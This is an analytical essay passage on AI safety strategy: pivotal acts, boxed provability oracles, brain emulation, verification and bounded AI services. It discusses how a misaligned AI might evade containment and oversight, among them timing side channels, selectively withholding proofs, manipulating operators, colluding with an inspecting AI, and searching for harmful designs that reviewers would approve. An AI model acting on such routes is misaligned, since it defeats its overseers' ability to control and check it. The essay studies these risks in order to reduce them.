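In an unfinished draft, Yudkowsky arrives at this design through a conversation between Alice, who wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob worries that the AI could tamper with the signal or manipulate the people who receive it. Alice runs it inside three layers of simulation, tells it nothing about humans and cuts its answers to a few bits. Bob replies that it could learn a lot from its own code and send extra information through the timing of its answers. Even a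 single bit is dangerous if the question is which of two policies is better for the world, because an AI with the wrong goals would recommend the policy that suited them. In the final design, people choose a theorem in advance, and the AI sends a proof to a simple checker, which outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it.

Bob accepts that this might work. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the AI can't make the checker output 1 for a theorem that isn't provable. The AI can still hold back a proof, so people learn little from a 0.

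Alice suggests using the oracle to settle the Riemann hypothesis and push mathematics two centuries ahead. Bob says that even MIRI's own research would hardly benefit, because the hard part is working out which theorems to prove. If MIRI had owned the oracle all along, he says, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's field would have gained perhaps a month. Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems. That would be more useful, but it would also give the AI a wide channel for influencing how people design future AIs, and Bob fears that the AI would hide a trick in its suggestions.

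The conversation makes a good case about work in which people don't know what to ask until they have mostly solved the problem. In other work they know beforehand. For example, the designers of a secure computer can often write down what an intruder must never be able to do before anyone knows how to prevent it. *Provably safe systems* (2023) imagines requiring proofs of such properties on a huge scale. DNA synthesis machines, drones and the chips in data centres would not run without a proof of safety, and even a very powerful AI could not get around this requirement by proving a false theorem.

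Many small answers could also add up to something large. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* mentions a way to extract complete designs from an oracle by searching one step at a time. To find a thousand-bit design that meets a formal specification, people could ask whether a suitable design exists that begins with 1, fix that digit according to the answer, and go on to the next. But a hostile AI could selectively withhold proofs to steer them towards whichever suitable design it preferred. They would be safe only if their specification ruled out every dangerous design. Nobody has a formal definition of a molecule that is safe for humans, and a proof wouldn't ensure that chip manufacturers install the checks.

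In a written dialogue in 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked Yudkowsky whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. He thought a shallow system might find the proof by memorizing enormous numbers of patterns from other proofs and searching very deeply. So he doesn't hold that every superhuman ability is dangerous. AI systems were writing original proofs by 2026, but nobody has found a theorem whose proof would actually get us an aligned superintelligence.

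#### From mathematics to science

Ngo then proposed science as a step up from theorem-proving, with alignment research as one example. Ngo and Yudkowsky identified three things that make science more dangerous. People have to judge the results, whereas a simple checker can verify a proof. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. It may also have to design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular consequences. An AI that only analysed existing data, such as records from a particle collider, would fall between mathematics and full science, but Yudkowsky saw no pivotal act that it could perform either.

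Ngo thought an AI could have enough ability to plan actions in the world to do science, but much less than a chief executive needs. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of this ability matters less than the machinery needed to produce it. In his analogy, someone in the 16th century who wanted a single dose of an mRNA vaccine would need nearly everything it takes to make a hundred million.

That description fits abilities that are useless until complete, but it fits less well when people can supply the missing part, for instance by designing the experiments and leaving only the analysis to the AI. Ngo suggested later in the dialogue that this kind of human help might let less general AIs achieve significantly more.

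### Burning all GPUs

Yudkowsky usually illustrates how much power a decisive act takes with the example of burning every GPU in the world, the chips used to train and run most large AI systems. In his example, the AI designs tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air, find the chips and melt them. He calls this a mild overestimate of the power required. He doesn't recommend it, because machines that have to work all over the Earth without hurting anyone would be needlessly hard to get right, and he says he has an easier act in mind. He expects every act that would work to be politically unacceptable, so he talks about one that he can honestly say he isn't proposing.

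The estimate is hard to check because nobody else can examine the easier act to tell how mild the overestimate is. His MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger (2023) suggests a similar level in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, where he compares the capabilities needed for a pivotal act to those needed to put on a plate two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, though not at the molecular level.

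The standard is this high because the act has to stop every other developer and keep them stopped. Yudkowsky expects, at best, between three months and two years from the first AGI to the point where too many groups can destroy the world with one. If the large developers all hold back, they only postpone that point, because chips and algorithms keep improving and smaller groups catch up. Bombing every chip factory would also fall short, because manufacturers would rebuild within a generation and better algorithms might meanwhile make old chips sufficient.

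But someone who expects catastrophe within two years should value a ten-year delay very highly, since it gives safety researchers at least five times as long. A delay that long changes the strategic situation, because it changes how soon anyone can build dangerous AI. If long delays count, P, the optimization a decisive task requires, is lower than the GPU example suggests. Bombing the factories wouldn't require an AI at all, although it would probably start a war.

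Melting the GPUs might not be enough either. Developers could switch to ordinary processors or design chips that the tiny machines don't recognize. An AI capable of the original act could presumably respond, but it would have to keep countering human engineers' workarounds, which takes much more than a single invention.

#### Tasks that nobody can practise

Yudkowsky's 2022 list also argues that developers can't train an AI system directly on decisive tasks. They usually give a system an ability by letting it practise, sometimes millions of times. They couldn't let it fail a million times at nanotechnology, and they wouldn't get a thousand tries at burning all GPUs, because other people would notice. The AI would have to apply what it learned on tasks it could practise to a very different one. Its good behaviour would have to carry over too, which Yudkowsky expects to be harder.

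Protein folding shows why this step is uncertain. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved much of that problem without anything like general intelligence. Ngo asked what makes designing nanomachines so different, and Yudkowsky agreed that a lot might depend on the answer. If the design work required no new kinds of thinking, Yudkowsky said, people might be able to do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold. He doubted this, but called it one of the more plausible miracles anyone could name in advance. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the broader pattern that systems far less general than people expected have solved several of AI's "grand challenges", including chess.

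This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about how general a system must be to do a particular task. It is weaker evidence that a decisive task will turn out the same way. AlphaFold's developers could train it on many known protein structures and measure its errors exactly, but there is no comparable collection of working nanofactories.

### What "people can't do it" means

Yudkowsky's argument against pivotal weak acts rests on the assumption that an AI is worth waiting for only if it can work out things that people couldn't. This leaves out tasks that people can think of but can't carry out.

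When a reader asked Bensinger why humans can't already perform pivotal acts, given that they can do science, he answered that people could build nanotechnology without AI or qualitatively superhuman thinking, but that dangerous AI will probably arrive first. In 2017 he and a colleague had drafted an estimate of how hard nanotechnology would be to build, measured in years of work by ten copies of John von Neumann, one of the best mathematicians of the 20th century. At a thousand times human speed, the copies would do 500 years of work in six months. Bensinger also thinks people could readily halt AI progress indefinitely if they could run a thousand copies of their top researchers at that speed.

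If he is right, a decisive task needn't involve any thought beyond human reach. This counts against the anchoring version of the argument much more than against the weakness version. The fast researchers would be emulations of human brains, which nobody can yet make. An AI that worked as quickly and in as many copies could do enormous harm if its goals were wrong, so it would hardly be passively safe.

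Money is a less promising exception, because rivals can use it too. Yudkowsky says that people can't solve the problem now partly because they face opponents of about their own ability who don't want it solved. An AI that makes everyone richer or more productive barely changes the balance between the two sides. To be decisive, it would have to help the people who want to stop dangerous projects more than it helps the people who run them.

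Ngo offered two candidate tasks whose main obstacle is agreement. One was to monitor every potential AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work together without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. The other was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs alarming enough to make the main decision-makers slow progress down. Yudkowsky replied that governments would not in practice accept monitoring strict enough to work. He added that the AI would contribute little to such a scheme, so people could set it up now if it were possible. He regarded arguments compelling enough to succeed as superhuman manipulation, about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI.

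His answer on persuasion covers only part of Ngo's suggestion. A demonstration can alarm people because of what it reveals, which takes no skill at manipulation. An AI that behaves dangerously in a controlled test provides such evidence without having to optimize hard. On monitoring, he overlooks the possibility that two governments would reject each other's inspectors but accept a machine that both had examined.

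Whether either idea would be enough is mostly a political question, which the dialogue barely covers. Ngo said he felt less expert on geopolitics, and the two went back to discussing how minds work. So the claim that P is high for tasks that depend on agreement rests on only a few sentences of argument.

### Danger in the plan itself

Because of the quantilizer theorems, the argument also needed the claim that plans able to change the strategic situation are unusually likely to be catastrophic. Much of the 2021 dialogue bears on this claim. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Yudkowsky asks the researcher Rohin Shah not to call the reasoning his "main argument", because Yudkowsky had tailored it to Ngo's questions.

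Ngo suggested that an AI might write excellent plans without pursuing any goals of its own, and leave people to read them and decide. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from "the work you're trying to do", however the system does it. He gave the example of a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind and emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. If building deadly nanomachines leads to more paperclips, the time machine will emit the instructions for building them without wanting anything.

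Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the dialogue, restated the point using the example of a plan for founding a company. Most such plans fail. One that made its owner rich almost every time, whatever went wrong, would have to contain ways of noticing obstacles and getting around them, perhaps including superb methods for finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weaknesses. A plan like that would be frightening no matter who or what produced it.

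Soares thinks that saving the world also takes a long series of clever actions that work in many circumstances, because if a few simple ones were enough, people could just start doing them. He compares a plan whose parts all push in the same direction to a laser. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, wastes resources and won't achieve much. But a plan that corrects for every disturbance will tend to correct for people who try to stop or redirect it. Its designers therefore want a peculiar kind of plan that overcomes almost all interference but gives way to theirs.

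#### Ngo's objections

Ngo asked about a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that it might be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build one. But he said it would become dangerous as soon as someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation.

Ngo also asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99 per cent of its time on the task and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1 per cent is lethal in a system that designs nanomachines, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never completed a thought about how to kill its operators.

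Yudkowsky also did not think that people could make a planner safe by limiting it to a short outline. A one-line program can safely print a high-level plan for saving the world, but the plan in his example just tells Ngo to go and do it. A useful outline must contain something that people couldn't have thought of, and Yudkowsky thought the danger came from how hard the system has to work to find it.

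More broadly, Ngo questioned whether any of this applies to the first systems that surpass people. Humans are inconsistent planners, and those systems may be only slightly more consistent. Developers could also limit a system's planning on purpose. For example, an AI trained only on tasks lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky considered such limits an obvious precaution but doubted that they would hold. As he recalled, one language model had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (fragments of words) and then handled about 4,000.

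The argument is most convincing for plans that have to defeat intelligent opponents, since a plan that can't handle resistance will fail. It is less convincing for difficult tasks in general. The organizers of a national vaccination campaign have to work around broken refrigerators, bad roads and false rumours, yet they will stop if the health ministry cancels the campaign. Soares accepts that people could in principle design an AI that plans this way, but he expects ordinary training not to produce one. He may be right, but that is a claim about training methods and doesn't follow from the difficulty of the task.

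For a quantilizer strong enough to do a decisive task, the risk is the share of successful plans that would end in catastrophe. Plans for stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI include both treaties and conquests. The dialogue gives some reason to think the catastrophic share is high, but no way to estimate it.

### Imitating human words

An AI that learned to think by copying people might share their limits and perhaps some of their decency. In item 32 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that copying human words cannot produce a powerful system of this kind, because words record only the surface of human thought and no dataset contains the processes underneath. A system trained on words alone might still become powerful if it developed an intelligence that works out what people would write, but it would no longer think as they do. Similarly, an actor playing Einstein would have to be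 a physicist to improvise new and correct physics.

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky gave a related answer to people who hope for a pivotal act that consists entirely of predicting text. He thinks that if the text is about deep, goal-directed reasoning, predicting it well enough is just another route to fully general abilities, and no safer than other routes.

A defender of imitation can grant most of this and still say that safety doesn't depend on human-like thought. Taylor's limit on a quantilizer applies to its plans, whatever process produced them. If an alien mechanism produces each plan about as often as people would, its strangeness does no harm. Text may also convey more of human thought than item 32 allows. Scientists who never meet build on each other's work through papers, although they already have human brains to supply what the papers leave out. Ngo pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020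 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without seeming very goal-directed.

This defence works only if the model's probabilities are accurate for very rare plans. Suppose people would never write a certain harmful plan, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this error, since someone who samples the model a few hundred times will almost certainly never see the plan. But a quantilizer with q = 10^-6 will choose it every time if it has the highest score. Imitation therefore offers good protection when people select weakly among the model's outputs, but much less when they select as strongly as a decisive task may require.

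Ngo said that he would be significantly less optimistic if developers couldn't get language models to reason without first training them on tasks in complex environments. Developers have since come to rely heavily on training by trial and error, but they apply it to models that have already learned from text, so this is not quite the situation Ngo described. Still, the strongest systems no longer only imitate human writing, so the safety of ordinary human writing is a weaker reason to trust them.

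### Which premises carry the weight

The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for the case that AGI will lead to ruin as explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger wrote his version in reply, as his own attempt rather than an official MIRI position. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", which has the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people do. In simplified form, the premises are:

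1. By default, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, unless they value human survival for its own sake.
2. By default, they won't value it.
3. Developers will soon make them capable enough to do it.
4. If the first three premises hold and no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination comes first, early systems will very likely kill everyone.
5. Neither breakthrough is likely to come in time.

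The first two premises introduce decisive tasks. If dangerous AGI is going to spread, careful developers will want to use their own AGI to stop it. Bensinger argues that they will struggle both to keep such a capable system from using dangerous strategies and to give it the right goal. He considers mild optimization as a way to avoid the first problem, but thinks it may severely limit what the system can do or lead it to find ways of becoming less mild.

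The argument depends heavily on Bensinger's claim that promising pivotal acts need new science. He argues that scientific work takes relentlessly focused thought, and that a system that directs its own thinking so strictly will be hard to keep from steering outside events. This reasoning doesn't apply if some decisive act consists mainly of inspection and record-keeping. Bensinger offers thin support for the central premise that no weak act would be enough. He cites the fact that nobody has come up with one, and he acknowledges that MIRI has not published a detailed write-up on pivotal acts.

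In a footnote, Bensinger nearly compares P with S, the most optimization a limited system can exert safely. He thinks the easiest pivotal acts are somewhat harder than the easiest ways for a misaligned AGI to seize power, and he expects AI to become capable of both around the same time. P would then be only slightly greater than S, and better computer security or a slightly easier decisive task might make it smaller.

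One reader of Bensinger's post objected that extra thinking speeds up technology less and less, because inventors also need experiments, which take time. If that is right, an AI would find it harder to seize power, so S is higher than Bensinger assumes. Inventing nanotechnology before a rival catches up would also be harder, as would other pivotal acts that depend on new inventions. Tasks that need no new invention would be no harder.

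## Tasks proposed as decisive yet achievable with modest optimization

Burning every GPU would take enormous optimization, but other tasks might change the strategic situation with much less. For each candidate, this section covers how far the AI has to depart from human behaviour; whether people can check what it produces; whether success would change who can build dangerous AI, how soon, or what anyone can do about it; and how critics reply.

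### Running researchers faster

Whole-brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of the person on a computer. In an example from Arbital, an AI can build molecular machines, but its designers have stopped it from modelling human minds in great detail. They tell it to build a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, and it works out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then scan fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed.

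Fifty people at that speed do 500,000 researcher-years of thinking in one calendar year, and each experiences about 27 years every day. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but they would no longer be racing against people who think as fast as they do, and they would have almost unlimited time to check their work. Arbital counts the scan as pivotal for that reason.

The figure of 500,000 overstates the gain for some kinds of work. For these researchers, a week-long laboratory experiment would last about 190 years, and a three-month training run for a large AI model would last 2,500 years. The extra speed helps most with mathematics, philosophy and software design. If progress on alignment depends mainly on experiments with large models, the advantage is much smaller.

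Once the emulations are running, they need not behave differently from humans, but the amount of activity still affects the risk. Suppose each researcher has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing something catastrophic. Over 500,000 researcher-years, the chance that at least one does is about 0.05 per cent. If the yearly chance is one in a million, it is 39 per cent. Ordinary researchers also live among people who can notice and stop them, whereas nobody outside could keep up with these fifty emulations.

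Building the device would still take difficult optimization. Arbital's example uses an AI with molecular nanotechnology, which is very far from anything people can do today. The plan moves the difficult optimization from alignment research to engineering, which helps only if the engineering AI is easier to control. Keeping it from modelling minds should make it easier to control, since it would then find people harder to manipulate. Neuroscientists might instead reach the same goal gradually, using narrow AI tools to trace neurons in microscope images. That would require far less optimization from any one system, but it would probably take longer than the two years or so that MIRI expects to have.

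People could check an emulation by comparing it with the original. Friends could talk to both, and psychologists could give both the same tests. But a copy slightly more impatient than the original might behave normally for a week and badly after a thousand years of experience, and no human has lived long enough to provide a comparison.

Arbital also describes how this research could end in catastrophe. A scan detailed enough to capture the tiny chemical packets at each synapse might reveal how the cortex works, and somebody could use that knowledge to build a brain-like AI with the wrong goals before any emulation was ready. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so almost everything about this candidate is conjecture.

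### Making people smarter

Arbital counts intelligence enhancement as pivotal only if it produces people clearly smarter than anyone alive now. That excludes a very expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of 5 IQ points and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart.

That last condition matters a great deal. If IQ scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 32 people in a million score above 160. Adding 5 points to everyone's score would raise this to about 123 in a million, and adding 15 points would raise it to about 1,350. Neither change would meet Arbital's standard if the newcomers were no smarter than the best existing researchers, but a field short of exceptional people might benefit enormously.

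Enhancing human intelligence would require less of an AI than brain emulation would. Biologists already look for genes linked to intelligence, and an AI that improved their statistics would stay close to ordinary scientific practice. Choosing the best of ten embryos takes 3.3 bits of selection. Much stronger selection would run into the usual problem with proxies, because a genetic score only approximates intelligence and may overlook harm to health or character. Treating adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but nobody knows whether a drug or gene therapy could have a large enough effect on an adult brain.

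Medical regulators already know how to supervise trials, and psychologists can measure whether a treatment improves test scores. It is harder to check whether the treatment makes people less kind or less cautious, and such changes would matter a lot if those people went on to design powerful AI.

Time is the main obstacle. Children whose parents selected embryos for intelligence would take about twenty years to become researchers, so this could be decisive only if something else held AI back in the meantime. An enhancement programme would also have to help cautious projects more than reckless ones, and nothing about the biology ensures that. Yudkowsky objected to making people richer because their opponents get richer too, and the same is true of intelligence if AI companies hire the enhanced people to build stronger systems.

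### Designing without acting

Some AI systems produce scientific designs, and people decide what to do with them. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early 2025 post by Mateusz, cites AlphaFold as a system that delivers important benefits and won't cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

Mateusz also describes a more ambitious laboratory assistant that would search for new drugs. It would read the literature, choose which chemicals to explore and test candidates on cells or organoids (small pieces of laboratory-grown tissue). A person or a non-AI program would have to approve each experiment. The assistant would need to understand chemistry and correct faults in its experiments, but its designers would try to keep it bad at persuasion and at the computer engineering needed to copy itself elsewhere. They would also steer it towards drugs similar to ones that people have already tested,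 which applies the anchoring approach to chemistry and has the same drawback.

The idea goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky proposed "Tool AI". A tool works out which action would score best and displays the answer, whereas an agent takes that action. Karnofsky thought a sufficiently general tool might help so much with AI safety that it would make earlier work on the subject moot.

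Mateusz groups the objections to Tool AI under three problems. In many fields, an agent is more useful than a system that only displays answers, so the people in charge have a reason to break the rules. The word "tool" is also vague enough that they can follow a rule's wording while ignoring its purpose. A capable system with goals may also find that acting more like an agent helps it achieve them. The first two problems would remain even if engineers knew how to build a safe tool.

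AlphaFold hasn't changed who can build dangerous AI. A design system could be decisive if it designed something decisive, such as Arbital's brain scanner. The system's operators would then need to know whether the design was safe to build.

### Can people check a decisive output?

In item 30 of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that no AI output could both save the world and be something people can check first. If people can't already perform a pivotal act, then in his view an AI that performs it must be relying on facts about the world that they don't know, at the very least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. They therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything else those actions will do. He adds that an AI whose plans people can understand completely in advance must be much weaker than they are in that field.

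He illustrates the problem with an air conditioner. If someone showed the design to people in the 13th century, they could examine every part and still not understand why cold air came out, because the machine relies on physical laws they hadn't discovered.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks item 30 is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. The post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* treats this as the likely root of the writer's much wider disagreement with him. The writer thinks that adopting Christiano's view of checking would bring their other views on AI mostly into line with his.

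Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anybody can quickly see whether the site works. The Instagram example is less reassuring, because users can tell whether their photos load but not whether a stranger can read their private messages.

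AI can also help with checking. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, considers a language model that writes an entire code base. Human reviewers would miss many subtle bugs, but if a second model pointed out a possible bug, judging whether it was real would be much easier for them than finding it themselves.

This works only if the second model reports the bugs it finds. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to collude. For example, an AI that designs nanomachines and another that inspects the designs might agree to divide the future between them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that deceptive collusion would need peculiar and fragile conditions, which developers can easily disrupt. Both writers were making predictions about systems much stronger than those that existed at the time.

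#### When checking fails

Sceptics say that the intuition behind Christiano's view comes from puzzles that happen to be easy to check. Computer programs are a counterexample, because it is easy to write one that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Christiano's side can answer that reviewers don't need a general method, because they can reject any program if they can't tell whether it will stop, and ask for a simpler one.

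That answer works when reviewers know that they don't understand something, because the difficulty of checking then makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous. The danger comes from outputs that look fine but aren't, and how often these get through depends heavily on whether anything is searching for them.

Suppose reviewers catch 99 per cent of harmful designs. That is good protection against honest mistakes. But if a hostile AI can predict the reviewers' decisions and generates 100 harmful designs, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that they would approve. With 500 designs, the chance is over 99 per cent. These reviewers can withstand roughly log2(100), or 6.6, bits of optimization aimed at deceiving them. Human approval is another proxy objective whose errors strong optimization can exploit.

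Item 30 goes too far in one respect. People can use something safely without foreseeing all its effects, as long as they rule out the unacceptable ones, which they often do through experience. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But experience can't protect people from an output whose first real test is also the decisive act.

#### A proof and a molecule

A formal proof is close to the ideal checkable output, as the provability oracle showed. If the AI can influence the world only through the proof checker's verdict, and people have chosen a harmless use for the theorem, there is almost no limit to how hard the AI can safely search for the proof.

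A molecule has no such checker, because its effects depend on the patient's body, other medicines and how many years have passed. If 3,000 volunteers take a drug and none suffers serious harm, investigators can be 95 per cent confident that it seriously harms fewer than about one person in 1,000 during a period as long as the trial. They learn very little about slower effects. An adversary could also design a molecule that is harmless until it comes into contact with a second substance. Even a small trial of a machine that copies itself in the open air might cause the catastrophe that testing is meant to prevent.

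Most engineering is somewhere in between. A bridge design can't be checked as conclusively as a proof, but the physics is familiar and engineers can add a large safety margin. The further a decisive task is from well-understood physics, the better item 30 applies to it. Of the candidates, it applies least to proofs about computer systems.

### Software and hardware with proofs

*Provably safe systems*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, bases its safety requirements on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a mathematical proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. Someone has to find the right algorithm, write the specification, write code that meets it and prove that it does. AI could do most of this work, but Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out.

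The finished programs would probably be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the knowledge, and other AI tools would extract it and rewrite it as code. This extraction and rewriting is the most speculative technical step, since nobody has done it for anything like a large language model.

Hardware that cannot run without a proof of safety might well be decisive. Tegmark and Omohundro would first protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. They note that controlling this sector could limit how fast the most advanced AI progresses. If every powerful chip required such a proof, a reckless developer would have nothing to train on. But governments would have to agree to impose the requirement on every manufacturer and find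 a way to deal with the chips already in use, and a proof cannot bring about that agreement.

In a smaller version that needs no global agreement, proofs could make individual data centres harder to break into and harder for an AI to escape from. This would raise S in the way Carlsmith hopes better computer security can, though it wouldn't be a pivotal act.

#### Where the guarantee stops

A proof covers only what its specification covers. Tegmark and Omohundro say that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but someone who logs in with a stolen password does not violate that specification. They also report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". Even a perfectly verified lock would have opened for anyone who guessed it. Specifying that a system won't drive humanity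 extinct is much harder than specifying either kind of access control.

The proof also relies on a model of the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when scientists revise the physics. He very much doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a practical AGI would never stray far from its original goal. This is a serious objection to proofs of AGI safety, but it matters much less for a firewall. In practice, the more common problem is that a real chip differs from the modeled one, and might overheat or leak secrets through how long its calculations take.

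Finally, somebody has to make sure that the proof applies to the system actually running. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann notes that a regulator or customer who didn't produce the proof needs a good reason to believe that it applies. She also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to place most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions, so they will need to audit those most carefully.

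#### What people have verified so far

The best older evidence comes from a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The project included seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Ammann reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

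AI is starting to reduce that effort. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying an Ars Technica report, describes a four-week project in which AI agents proved some security properties of the Signal messaging protocol. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and showed that no proof was possible while they remained, which is evidence that it doesn't approve everything. The project didn't cover the whole app, it built on Signal's earlier work, and people still reviewed the key stages.

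The UK's Safeguarded AI programme attempted something much closer to a decisive task. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, gave it £59 million. According to *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren*, an article in the German technology magazine t3n, the aim was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that could assess whether other AI systems were safe to use in critical areas such as transport and energy. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, joined as scientific director. Gatekeepers were still hypothetical at that point, and formal verification worked only for fairly small systems.

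The applications were also modest by the standards of this debate. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) lists nine UK research teams, two led from Oxford. One Oxford team set out to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, using learning methods that electricity companies had avoided because nobody could guarantee their safety.

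The programme then changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA cancelled plans to fund a dedicated team to develop the necessary machine learning because general AI models were improving so quickly that many of the same abilities would soon be available anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that AI progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. By May 2026, Ammann considered a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely and had shifted the programme's focus to making society more resilient.

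The results ARIA had described by mid-2026 were mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and began working with companies to test AI tools. ARIA was still inviting some teams to verify security-critical software and others to attack it. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it may yet produce much more substantial results, such as the verified firewall for power and water systems that its previous director favoured.

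So far, this candidate's history suggests that P is not its main obstacle. The technical work became easier as AI improved, but the hope that governments would require it faded. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about politics more than his claim that a decisive task needs thoughts that people can't check.

### Dividing the work into services

Other researchers have proposed general designs for AI that could perform tasks like these. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks developers can get superintelligent abilities from many separate services rather than from one agent that pursues its own plans. Some of these services would develop new services, so AI research could speed up without any one system improving itself.

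His example is engineering design. One component talks to the client and turns vague wishes into a description, and another turns that description into technical specifications. The core of the system generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, and people decide what to build. No component has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Developers would also tend to remove unrelated behaviour, because it wastes resources.

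Drexler applies the same approach to a MIRI example in which a superintelligence tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments. He replies that nobody needs to give one system all of cancer research. Different systems could plan experiments, analyse data and compare proposals, while people approve funding, animal experiments and clinical use, as laws and institutional rules already require.

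Drexler says that strong optimization for a limited task can constrain a system and reduce unintended effects, so this is not really a proposal for modest optimization. If he is right, the number of bits is a poor guide to danger, since 40 bits of optimization applied to finding a light aircraft wing may be much safer than 10 bits applied to gaining influence over a government. The argument's threshold, S, would then have to vary with the kind of task. His view is most plausible when people can measure exactly what they want. He acknowledges that competition could also produce perversely attractive systems, much as some news spreads widely whether or not it is true.

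The same problem affects advice. If developers reward an adviser for good final results, it can improve its score by manipulating clients into accepting its plan. Drexler would instead score each option on what would happen if the client chose it, so persuading the client wouldn't raise the score. He expects senior officials to keep control of strategy this way. When time is short, they could choose quickly and by instinct from a menu of excellent options. Such a quick choice provides very weak oversight if the system that wrote the menu has goals of its own.

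Services could help with any of the decisive tasks above, but they would also be available to people with other aims. Drexler warns that services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. A careful developer could follow his design to avoid creating an agent, but others could still create one.

### A zone between useful and dangerous ability

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz starts from a similar idea and asks how uneven a system's abilities can be. Each ability is a separate dimension. Some combinations of abilities are enough to deliver the main benefits of superintelligence, and some are enough to cause catastrophe. Mateusz conjectures that there is a "Goldilocks Zone" of combinations that are enough for the benefits but not for catastrophe. A system that is superb at protein chemistry and hopeless at persuasion might be in this zone, even though no single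 level of overall intelligence is both useful and safe.

Designers would limit the system's effects both within its field and outside it, and ask how easily people can interrupt it in each case. The greater the possible harm, the more certain they should be that they can stop it in time. This requires a good understanding of the field, so Mateusz rules out automating alignment research as a whole but allows some subtasks that people can reliably check.

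Under an unusual proposal called "Sumerian containment", developers would train a scientific AI only on texts translated into Sumerian, and a weaker program would translate its answers into English only if they were about medicine. An AI that escaped would struggle to persuade anybody, and sudden bursts of Sumerian on the internet would reveal the escape. Mateusz doesn't necessarily take the proposal seriously, but it shows how ignorance can limit an AI. Such a limit is fragile, because a capable system with internet access could learn English.

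As evidence that an AI can be strong in one ability and weak in another, Mateusz notes that OpenAI's o1 model answered PhD-level science questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses. This shows how uneven a model's abilities were in early 2025, but it doesn't show that developers could keep them uneven on purpose while making the model much stronger. The evidence from humans is mixed. Dyscalculia impairs arithmetic without lowering general intelligence, but scores on most mental tests tend to rise and fall together. MIRI also makes the point that abilities are linked, in its argument about red and blue cars. The post leaves open whether the zone exists.

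One commenter objected that even a very useful bounded system wouldn't stop others from building an unbounded one, so whoever controls the bounded one should aim for a pivotal act. Mateusz hopes instead that companies and governments might stop assuming they have to race towards AGI if bounded systems could deliver most of the benefits with little loss of profit. But Mateusz also says the largest AI companies aren't interested in systems that are safe because they're bounded.

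### Predicting without pursuing goals

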